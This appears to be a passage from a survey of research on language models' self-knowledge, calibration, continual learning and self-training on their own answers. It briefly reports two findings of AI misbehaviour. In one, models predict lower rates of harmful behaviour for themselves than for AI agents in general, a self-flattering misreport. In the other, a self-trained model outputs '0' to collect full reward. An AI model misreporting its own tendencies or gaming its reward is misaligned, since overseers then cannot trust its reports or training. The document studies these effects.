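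Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models could notice changes to their own internal activity. To find the internal pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capitals and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activity, and asked if it noticed one. He added the pattern in some trials and nothing in others. When he added it, the model sometimes reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the answer, so the information must have come from inside the network.

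Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best strength and place in the network. In another experiment, Lindsey made it appear that a model had answered with the out-of-place word "bread". When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity before asking, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checked its earlier activity to decide whether the word was intended.

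This is good evidence that models have some access to their internal states. But Lindsey stresses that they usually fail, and that the experiments put them in an unnatural situation. Noticing an artificial disturbance is also different from noticing a gap in one's knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, predict their own behaviour. They measured how often the models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the models to predict these rates in different situations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

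When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the correlation was 0.28. It was higher still, at 0.35, for other models' predictions about *themselves*. The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI systems behave, which they apply to themselves with a flattering bias. They reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

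The results for ability are especially relevant to choosing what to learn. Largely the same subjects were hard for every model, so little about each model's ability was specific to it. Models' predictions of their own accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.43, while the average accuracy of the other models correlated with it at 0.83. An engineer trying to guess which subjects will be hard for a new model would do better to look up other models' scores than to ask the model.

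Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. A continual learner faces this problem with every update to its weights.

The two studies are compatible. Lindsey asked about a state that existed in the network at that moment, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about general tendencies, which a model can't observe directly and has to infer. Confidence in a particular answer is closer to the kind of state Lindsey asked about. The probabilities behind the answer are present in the network, and Yax and colleagues could read consistency from activity halfway through the network, before the model had produced any output.

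### Is this enough to direct learning?

Current models can identify gaps in their knowledge better than chance, and the trivia results show how useful this would be. On 1,000 such questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get about 68 wrong. If it checked only the 178 questions it marked as unknown, it would find about 32 of those errors, compared with about 12 in a random selection of the same size. It would still miss more than half of its errors because it marked those questions as known, and it would need feedback it hadn't requested to find them.

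A model's confidence can be calibrated when someone can supply graded examples of the same kind of question. Without them, the model's stated confidence is much less reliable than its ranking of which answers are more likely to be right. This matters most when the model has to decide for itself whether to ask a question, and less when a developer lets it ask a fixed number each day, since it then needs only the ranking.

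Acting on self-knowledge is the weakest of the three abilities, but a simple rule outside the model can supply it. Cao and colleagues needed only 100 marked problems and a small classifier to decide when another attempt was worthwhile. A rule for learning would be harder to build, because it would also have to predict whether practice would help.

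## How should a learner treat new information it is unsure of?

A learner that has picked a useful lesson still has to decide how much to trust it. Suppose a delivery robot estimates that a trip takes 10 minutes, and a courier reports that it takes 16. The robot could keep its estimate, adopt the courier's, or choose a figure in between.

The best compromise depends on how wrong each figure is likely to be. Let $v$ be the variance of the robot's own estimate, meaning its expected squared error, and let $r$ be the variance of the courier's report. If the robot moves a fraction $K$ of the way towards the report, and the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of its new estimate is

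$$(1-K)^2 v + K^2 r$$

This is smallest when

$$K = \frac{v}{v+r}$$

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both errors follow a bell curve. If both variances are 4 (typical errors of about 2 minutes), $K$ is 1/2 and the new estimate is 13 minutes, with a variance of 2. But if the robot wrongly sets the variance of its old estimate to 0.25, $K$ is about 0.06 and the new estimate is only about 10.35 minutes.

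The rule needs estimates of both the learner's own uncertainty and the source's reliability, and a mistake in either is equally harmful. If the robot instead puts the *courier's* variance at 0.25, it moves to about 15.65. In both cases its expected squared error is about 3.6, compared with 2 for the right step and 4 for ignoring the report. Either mistake loses more than three-quarters of the report's benefit.

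The robot also needs to know where its information comes from, because the rule assumes that errors are independent. If three people repeat a figure they all got from one courier, and the robot counts them as three separate reports, its estimate goes to 13, then 14, then 14.5, although the evidence justifies only 13.

The calculation also assumes that the trip time never changes. Each report lowers the robot's variance, so after a hundred reports a new one moves the estimate only about 1% of the way toward the reported time. If roadworks then double the trip time, the robot will take a very long time to notice. A continual learner has to let its uncertainty grow again, either gradually or when its predictions start to fail. Anderson and Perlis's learner did the second, relearning everything after three failed expectations.

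### Applying the rule to weights

A neural network spreads what it knows over many weights, so it has no single estimate to adjust. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, gets around this by treating each weight as a separate estimate and penalizing changes to the important ones. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after an old task, training on a new one minimizes

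$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

$\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ approximates the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers. $F_i$ is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change those answers.

For a single weight, this is the variance rule with $F$ in place of $1/v$. Suppose the old task left the weight at 10 with $F = 1/4$, and the loss on the new task is $(\theta-16)^2/8$, which corresponds to a variance of 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the total is smallest when the weight is 13. If $F$ is 4 instead, which corresponds to a variance of 0.25, the total is smallest when the weight is about 10.35.

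Sayna Ebrahimi and colleagues (2020) gave each weight in the network a mean and a standard deviation, which represents its uncertainty. Both change during training. The smaller a weight's standard deviation, the lower its learning rate, so new tasks change a weight less when earlier tasks have left little uncertainty about its value.

How well such methods work depends on the importance estimate, which is only an approximation. *Meta Continual Learning* (Vuorio, Cho and colleagues, 2018) therefore trained a small second network to predict how far each weight should move. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a network learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and then had to tell all ten apart. The new method reached 82%, compared with earlier results, quoted in the paper, of 53% for elastic weight consolidation and 71% for well-tuned ordinary training. Elastic weight consolidation did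 better than ordinary training in another test, where each new task shuffled the pixels differently. It reached about 98%, while the new method and ordinary training both reached about 95.5%. In the robot experiments, the elastic weight consolidation penalty prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning.

These methods estimate how uncertain each weight is, which isn't the same as knowing what one doesn't know. Suppose a model predicts a trip's length by adding two weights, one for driving and one for parking. Its training data includes many trips that took 10 minutes in total, but never the two parts separately. The weights could be 9 and 1, or 4 and 6, so each is very uncertain. The model can still predict the total reliably, but not how long parking takes.

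Elastic weight consolidation would get this case wrong in a different way. It evaluates each weight separately, and because changing either one alone would spoil the prediction, it would treat both as well established. It would then resist a correction from 4 and 6 to 9 and 1, even though that would leave the total unchanged.

To find out which questions it can answer, a learner has to check how much its *answers* vary across the weights that fit its data. Mutual-information scores do this by comparing several models. Elastic weight consolidation uses an estimate of the learner's state to control learning by slowing it down, but the estimate doesn't identify which questions the learner would get wrong, so it is of little use for deciding what to study or when to ask for help.

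### Learning less where the model is confident

Recent methods for language models use the model's uncertainty about each token instead. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training text. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang et al., 2026) argues that most forgetting comes from "confident conflicts", tokens where the model confidently predicted something else, because training has to change the weights a lot to overturn a strong prediction. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has produced itself, which contains few such conflicts. This may be why it tends to cause less forgetting.

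When Diao and colleagues left out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, forgetting almost disappeared. Their full method keeps every token but gives it a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and $H_t$ is the entropy of its 20 most likely tokens. If the model assigns 97% to one token and 1% to each of three others, the correct token gets about 6% of its usual weight in training. If it assigns 25% to each of the four, the correct token gets 46% of its usual weight.

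The table shows scores on the skill the models trained for, followed by the change in their average score on general tests.

| Model and skill | Before training | Standard training | Entropy-adaptive | General tests, standard | General tests, entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
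| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | −4.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, using tools | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | −6.3 | −3.6 |

The method reduced forgetting in every case and lost little of the new skill. But three of the five models improved by only about a point under standard training, so their results are little evidence of how well models learn with the method. The 32B model is the best evidence, because it gained almost 22 points and still forgot less.

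High uncertainty doesn't always mean there is something to learn, as with the fair coin, because entropy is also high when several words would do equally well. Some of the conflicts may also be about wording. Diao and colleagues give the example of a training text that uses "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". A learner can reasonably resist changing its vocabulary, but treating a factual correction the same way would be a mistake.

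Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and can preserve a model's confident errors. In people, by contrast, feedback corrects confident errors especially well. The variance rule allows such corrections because it also uses an estimate of the report's variance, $r$. If the robot's variance is 0.25 but the report comes from a stopwatch with a variance of 0.01, $K$ is 0.96 and the estimate moves almost all the way to 16. Entropy-adaptive training has no equivalent of $r$, so it treats a correction from a medical textbook the same as one from an anonymous forum.

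### When a model learns facts it didn't know

According to the variance rule, a learner that knows nothing about a subject can safely take a large step. But in language models, learning unfamiliar facts can damage other knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S, using factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

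To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time. If none of these 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

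The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As they did learn them, they began to get other questions wrong, including questions the original model could answer. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, as fractions of the whole training set. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end of training. The damage was much worse in a copy that trained only on unknown facts. At the end it answered just 56% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right, down from 96% earlier in training.

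The most useful training facts were those the model got right only some of the time. Training on them led to 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, mainly because the model improved on other facts of this kind. This resembles the region of proximal learning in people, and it gives developers a reason to test how often a model gets facts right before choosing its training data. But this testing took over 15 million model runs for the whole dataset. In a preliminary comparison, asking the model how likely the correct answer was to be true identified unknown facts less well.

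Gekhman and colleagues tested three remedies: stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, and replacing their answers with "I don't know". With the "I don't know" answers, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. It was therefore right on about 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%, compared with 43% and 57% without the change. That is an improvement if wrong answers do enough harm. But all three remedies work largely by not teaching the model the new facts, so they don't help a continual learner that needs those facts.

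### Why new facts damage old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) found the same effect in three open models from the Qwen and Llama families. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, the smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts fell from 93% to 78%. Its accuracy on half-known facts fell further, from about 64% to 43%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy on the well-known facts stayed around 96%.

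To find the cause, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but with a million facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by up to 39 points and the random names by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

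| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two parts replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Extending the variance rule to two quantities shows what goes wrong. Suppose the robot also has an estimate for a second trip, and the errors in the two estimates have covariance $c$, perhaps because both routes cross the same bridge. A report $e$ about the first trip, whose estimate is $m$, should then change the second estimate by

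$$\frac{c}{v+r}\,(e-m)$$

With a covariance of 3, the courier's report adds 2.25 minutes to the second estimate. This is sensible if the trips share a bridge, but otherwise it introduces an error. A network makes such changes whenever two representations are similar, even if one fact has no bearing on the other. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the network more likely to put Milan there too. Even a learner that correctly judges that it doesn't know where Bergadena is can damage what it knows about Milan if it can't tell which of its beliefs the new fact should affect.

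Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then taught the model new facts while penalizing differences between its output probabilities and the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before, and its final accuracy on old facts was 91%, compared with 78% to 84% under elastic weight consolidation and other limits on weight changes. Kaplan and colleagues explain that only some weight changes affect the answers, and a penalty on weights can't target only those changes. This is further evidence that uncertainty about weights is a poor guide to what a model knows. However, self-distillation preserves old answers whether or not they were right.

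Kaplan and colleagues think interference between similar facts is the main cause, while Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a habit of giving answers it had no basis for. If it were only a habit, random names should have taught it as well as realistic ones, unless the model learned to guess only when it saw an odd identifier, which wouldn't show up in questions about real cities. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, learning where places were also made the model worse at unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. This suggests a more general effect, though interference could have contributed too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that answer even in irrelevant contexts.

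In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to answer when it should refuse. They trained Qwen3 4B on ordinary conversations, in which one answer may contain many facts, and varied how many of those facts the model already knew while keeping the questions and the number of refusals the same. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 requests after training only on known facts, 13 after training on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, and 4 after training only on unknown ones.

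The share of correct statements was 52% with only known facts and about 39% in both other cases. Unlike in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, then, the damage wasn't proportional to the number of unknown facts. The training answers also differed in length, which may have affected the results.

Becker and colleagues also compared ways of removing unknown facts from the training answers. One uses the probability the model assigns to each statement. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, asks the model five questions about each statement and keeps the statement only if the model recalls it consistently. The table gives results for the same 500 biographies. The figures for false statements are calculated from the other figures.

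| Training answers | Refusals | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Filtered by probability | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Filtered by recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Filtering by recall removed most of the false statements but also half of the true ones. The model also refused some requests for creative writing. Filtering by probability removed about a third of the false statements with almost no downside, so it may be better where people can check the answers.

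### Notes that a learner can withdraw

In all these experiments, the training answers were assumed to be correct, so none of them tested how a model should learn from a source that is often wrong. A model's weights also have no obvious place to record a fact's source. If a model learns from a website that later turns out to be unreliable, it can't simply look up which of its beliefs depended on that site.

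External memory makes it much easier to track what a belief is based on and what depends on it. Claude's note about the healing station at Mt. Moon, for example, could have listed the observations behind it and the travel plans that relied on it. Claude would then have known which plans to reconsider once the note proved wrong. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system similarly stored the reasons for each belief and, when a reason failed, withdrew the beliefs that depended on it.

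*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen et al., 2026) tested a system that keeps notes of this kind. One language model makes several attempts at a task, such as a text adventure game. After each attempt, a second model reviews it and rewrites the first model's instructions, without changing either model's weights.

Lou and colleagues used a program to produce the final rules for this review. It repeatedly had a model propose changes to the rules and kept each change that led to more improvement on a set of test tasks. Under the resulting rules, the reviewer must separate observations from hypotheses and store each finding with the conditions in which it held. For text adventures, one rule reads: "A command is verified only from the source state in which it succeeded." If the player ignored a piece of advice, the reviewer must treat that advice as untested.

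The rules for customer-service tasks also rank sources. The reviewer should give the most weight to explicit results from the program that scores the attempt, and shouldn't accept the first model's claims about company policy as authoritative. It should keep a confirmed result unless later evidence contradicts it. These rules are a rough version of the variance rule, with labels such as "verified" and "uncertain" instead of variances.

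The table compares the system with three alternatives. Scores are shares of the maximum, averaged over several attempts at each task, with later attempts counting more.

| Tasks | No learning | Keeps its full history | Reviewer with unoptimized rules | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games used to develop the rules | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.396 |
| New games | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
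| Familiar types of website | 0.563 | 0.619 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| New types of website | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.766 |

Keeping the full history helped only on familiar types of website, so having the information available wasn't enough. The optimized rules did better in every case, including on games and websites that weren't used to develop them.

However, the rules also tell the reviewer how to plan routes, when to explore and how to use a limited number of steps. Lou and colleagues tested all the rules together, so their results don't show how much the labels on findings contributed. Removing only the rules about labels and repeating the experiment would be a better test.

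The tasks also made it fairly easy to decide what to trust, because each game started from the same position and a command that had worked would normally work again in the same situation. The notes only had to last three to six attempts. A household robot's notes would have to last years while people moved the furniture and replaced the dishwasher, so the robot would need to know when a finding had become too old to trust.

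A deployed system could combine both kinds of storage by keeping a new finding in its notes and training on it only after other evidence confirms it. The method in *Language Models Need Sleep* already moves recent lessons into the weights on a schedule, and a confirmation rule could decide which ones to move. None of these experiments tests such a rule. The rule would have to count only independent sources, because a model gains no new evidence by rereading its own notes or training on its own answers.

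## What happens to learning when self-assessment is wrong?

Overconfidence tends to do more lasting damage than underconfidence, as it did to the students who stopped practising definitions too soon. A learner that is sure of a wrong answer doesn't ask about it, so nothing corrects the mistake or the confidence. Doubting a right answer wastes a question, but the learner finds out that it was right and can raise its confidence.

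### Errors the learner never checks

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers. It is confident about 800, of which 120 are wrong, and unsure about the other 200, of which 80 are wrong. Someone has time to check 100 answers.

If the system submits its 100 least confident answers, and errors are equally common throughout the 200 it is unsure of, the checks find 40 errors, compared with 20 in a random 100. A second round of 100 checks finds the other 40 errors among the unsure answers. The 120 errors in answers the system was confident about remain, so 12% of its answers are still wrong.

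The usual remedy is to use some of the checks on randomly chosen confident answers. Suppose 20 of the first 100 checks are used this way. They find three errors on average, whereas 20 more checks of doubtful answers would have found eight. The system corrects fewer errors that day, but it has a 96% chance of discovering at least one confident error. Three errors in 20 also suggest that only about 85% of its confident answers are right, which is a serious problem if it had claimed 97%.

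Random checks also provide an estimate of the total number of errors. Each confident answer had a 1 in 40 chance of being checked, so each error found there stands for about 40. Each doubtful answer had an 80 in 200 chance, so each error found there stands for 2.5. On average, the checks find 3 confident errors and 32 doubtful ones, which gives an estimate of $3 \times 40 + 32 \times 2.5 = 200$, the true total. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Alina Beygelzimer, Sanjoy Dasgupta and John Langford, 2009) uses the same weighting for training. Its learner gives every example some chance of being queried, so misplaced confidence can't permanently exclude part of the data.

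The random checks help more if the confident errors have common causes. If four misconceptions each cause 30 of the 120 errors, 20 checks have a slightly better than even chance of exposing any particular misconception, and correcting it might fix all 30 errors. If the errors are unrelated, the checks lead to fixes for only the three errors they find.

Researchers call such confident errors *unknown unknowns*. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) argue that these errors often cluster because they come from gaps in the training data. For example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may confidently call a white dog a cat. Their method groups confident predictions with similar features and checks a few from each group. It then focuses on the groups where it has found errors, while still sampling the others.

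When confident errors are very rare, finding one by random checking takes many checks. If one confident answer in a thousand is wrong, 20 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding an error. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost instead paid people to find web pages that a classifier would misjudge, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Unlike choosing pages at random or by the classifier's confidence, this method lets people use their knowledge of the world to guess where the classifier has gone wrong.

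### Learning from one's own answers

All these remedies need someone who knows the right answers. When nobody does, a model can use its own answers as labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times and training rewards answers that match the most common one. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, without the solutions, raised its accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

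Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards confidence directly. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's prediction for token $t$ and $U$ gives every possible token the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no preference among tokens and grows as its predictions become more definite. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with the true answers. It also raised the model's score on programming problems from 9.3% to 15.3%, which training with true mathematics answers did not.

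A model can learn from its own judgement only if that judgement is better than its typical answer. The *generation-verification gap*, which Liu and van der Schaar cite as a reason why self-improvement stalls, measures the difference. Song and colleagues define it in *Mind the Gap* (2024) in essentially this way:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers the model prefers after checking} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

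Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and its own check accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then $0.54/(0.54 + 0.20) = 73\%$ of the accepted answers are right, 13 points more than among all its answers. If the check accepted 90% of the wrong answers too, this gap would be zero.

Larger models don't always have larger gaps. Song and colleagues measured the gap on grade-school mathematics as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. When Qwen-1.5 models gave a one-word verdict on each answer, the gap rose from −1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 7.5% at 7 billion, then fell to −6.1% at 14 billion. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, the gap was positive at every size from 1.8 billion up, but never above 4%.

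*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that self-training on majority votes will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. But this training tends to close that gap, because it makes single answers agree with the vote. Once all the answers agree, the vote provides no further training signal. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own majority votes for 20 steps. Its single answers on held-out problems improved by about 24 points, while the majority vote over 64 answers improved by less than 3.

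### How far self-training gets by model size

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-training with training on true answers, using puzzles in which the model must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. In the simplest version of self-training, the model writes several solutions and judges each one repeatedly. Training then makes the solutions it usually accepts more likely relative to those it usually rejects. In a more elaborate version, the model revises rejected solutions and learns to prefer a revision that passes its own check.

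The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight. The table gives the best result from one round of self-training for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Parameters | Before training | Best self-training | True answers | Share of the true-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
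| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Choosing the best of five settings by test score overstates the benefit of self-training, especially for the smallest model, which three of the settings made worse. Qi and colleagues found that small models often turned right solutions into wrong ones when trying to correct them. But the comparison covers only one model family and one kind of puzzle. Intuitor improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model, partly by stopping its repetitive output, so size alone doesn't determine whether self-training works.

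More rounds helped only a little. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.1% after three rounds of simple self-training, but 52.6% when the last round used true answers. Self-training barely changed how often at least one of 32 attempts was right, so the model mostly became more likely to produce solutions it could already find. After training on open-ended problems, where its own checks were probably less reliable, the same model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test.

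### When self-training collapses

Longer self-training can make a model worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the effect of rewarding the majority answer to a single question. If that answer has probability $p$, a fully optimized update changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, the odds of the majority answer double with each update, and its probability goes from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. A real training step moves only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so errors grow in the same way as correct answers.

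He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the model's majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers. Then the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initially preferred answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

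*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example of such a collapse. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning on two questions, one about the amount of sugar in a solution and one about the top speed of a wheel, but gave "0" as its final answer to both. All its attempts gave the same answer, so it received the full reward.

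Rewarding agreement on each question doesn't by itself explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions. The number of questions seems to matter. With training steps held constant, He et al. saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Training on each problem strengthens the preferred answer to that problem and any tendency shared across problems, such as a slight preference for "0". With $N$ problems, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, but all of them strengthen the shared tendency. More problems therefore give the shared tendency more time to take over before the individual answers settle.

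In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when

$$\lambda^2 N G \approx 2.6$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, and $G$ is larger when the model is less confident at the start. Suppose each problem has two possible answers and the model gives its preferred one a 62% chance, so $G$ is about 0.51. With an invented $\lambda$ of 0.05, collapse begins at about 2,000 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers that to about 500.

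Ding then tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time, so developers can't yet use the theory to work out how much self-training is safe.

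### Why some wrong labels do little harm

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its confidence in those wrong answers increased, but its scores on other mathematics tests improved.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation. Training combines the updates from a batch of problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if they push the model in the same direction. If each reward has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, the expected update is

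$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update from correct rewards. With 30% of the rewards reversed, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the true update, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the update points away from the true one. Values slightly above 1 result from estimation error.

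| Rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting on the same answers gave 7.5% wrong rewards and scored 1.00, so its errors behaved like random ones, which helps to explain its early success. Self-training was still less effective than training on true answers. Training on true answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote on 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5% in 20 steps, while self-training reached 77.2%.

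Those 20 steps are also far fewer than the 1,000 or so that He and colleagues' most stable run lasted before it collapsed. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. This could be the start of the kind of shared drift that Ding describes, but neither study shows that it is.

The two studies also seem to give conflicting advice. Wilson et al. recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could accumulate if a model keeps returning to the same ones. He et al. found that repeating 32 problems hundreds of times was safer than using thousands of problems. They explain that the model mostly memorizes its answers to the small set, which changes little else. A deployed learner can't rely on this because it constantly encounters new problems.

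Several proposed remedies make the majority vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question, and its votes stayed accurate in tests where ordinary majority voting deteriorated sharply. But a model with a firm misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with an outside tool, which can override a popular wrong answer.

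Self-checking can also work when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, two small models were trained on a puzzle where given numbers are combined to reach a target. The models judged their own solutions, and doing so required only arithmetic. Around training step 200, their judgements became less accurate as they found solutions that the check wrongly accepted, but then the accuracy of their judgements partly recovered, and the share of puzzles they really solved kept rising. Many questions that a household robot or an office assistant faces have no comparably simple check.

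### When self-knowledge goes out of date

Even a learner that starts with good self-knowledge can lose it, because every update changes what it knows. Suppose a model asks for help whenever fewer than 80% of its attempts at a question agree. On one question it gives the same wrong answer in 12 of 20 attempts, so it would ask for help. But if it first trains on its own majority answer, it may become confident enough in the error to repeat it in 19 of 20 attempts, and then it won't ask.

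Wilson and colleagues measured an early stage of this by comparing how often a model's answers agreed with its majority vote and how often they were correct. Agreement was initially 9 percentage points higher than accuracy. The gap grew to 15 points after 20 steps of majority-vote training, but stayed between 9 and 10 when the model was trained on true answers instead. This suggests that the increase came from the model rewarding itself, and not just from further training.

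Old judgements can also lose their value while remaining accurate. In the same study, labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model, but they produced much less of the useful update.

Ordinary training methods don't prevent the drift. Lanpei Li and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, found that methods designed to limit forgetting in image classifiers do not automatically make them well calibrated. Standard corrections adjust a model's confidence using labelled examples, but examples from the latest task may provide little information about earlier tasks. Li and colleagues therefore use a form of replay, keeping some examples from earlier tasks and including them whenever they recalibrate the model.

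Another remedy is to make calibration part of the training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) had language models state their confidence with each answer, and added a penalty based on the Brier score to the usual reward for being right. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, whereas their version improved it without reducing accuracy. But confidence hardly moved in the similar attempt with Qwen3-14B, so the method doesn't always work.

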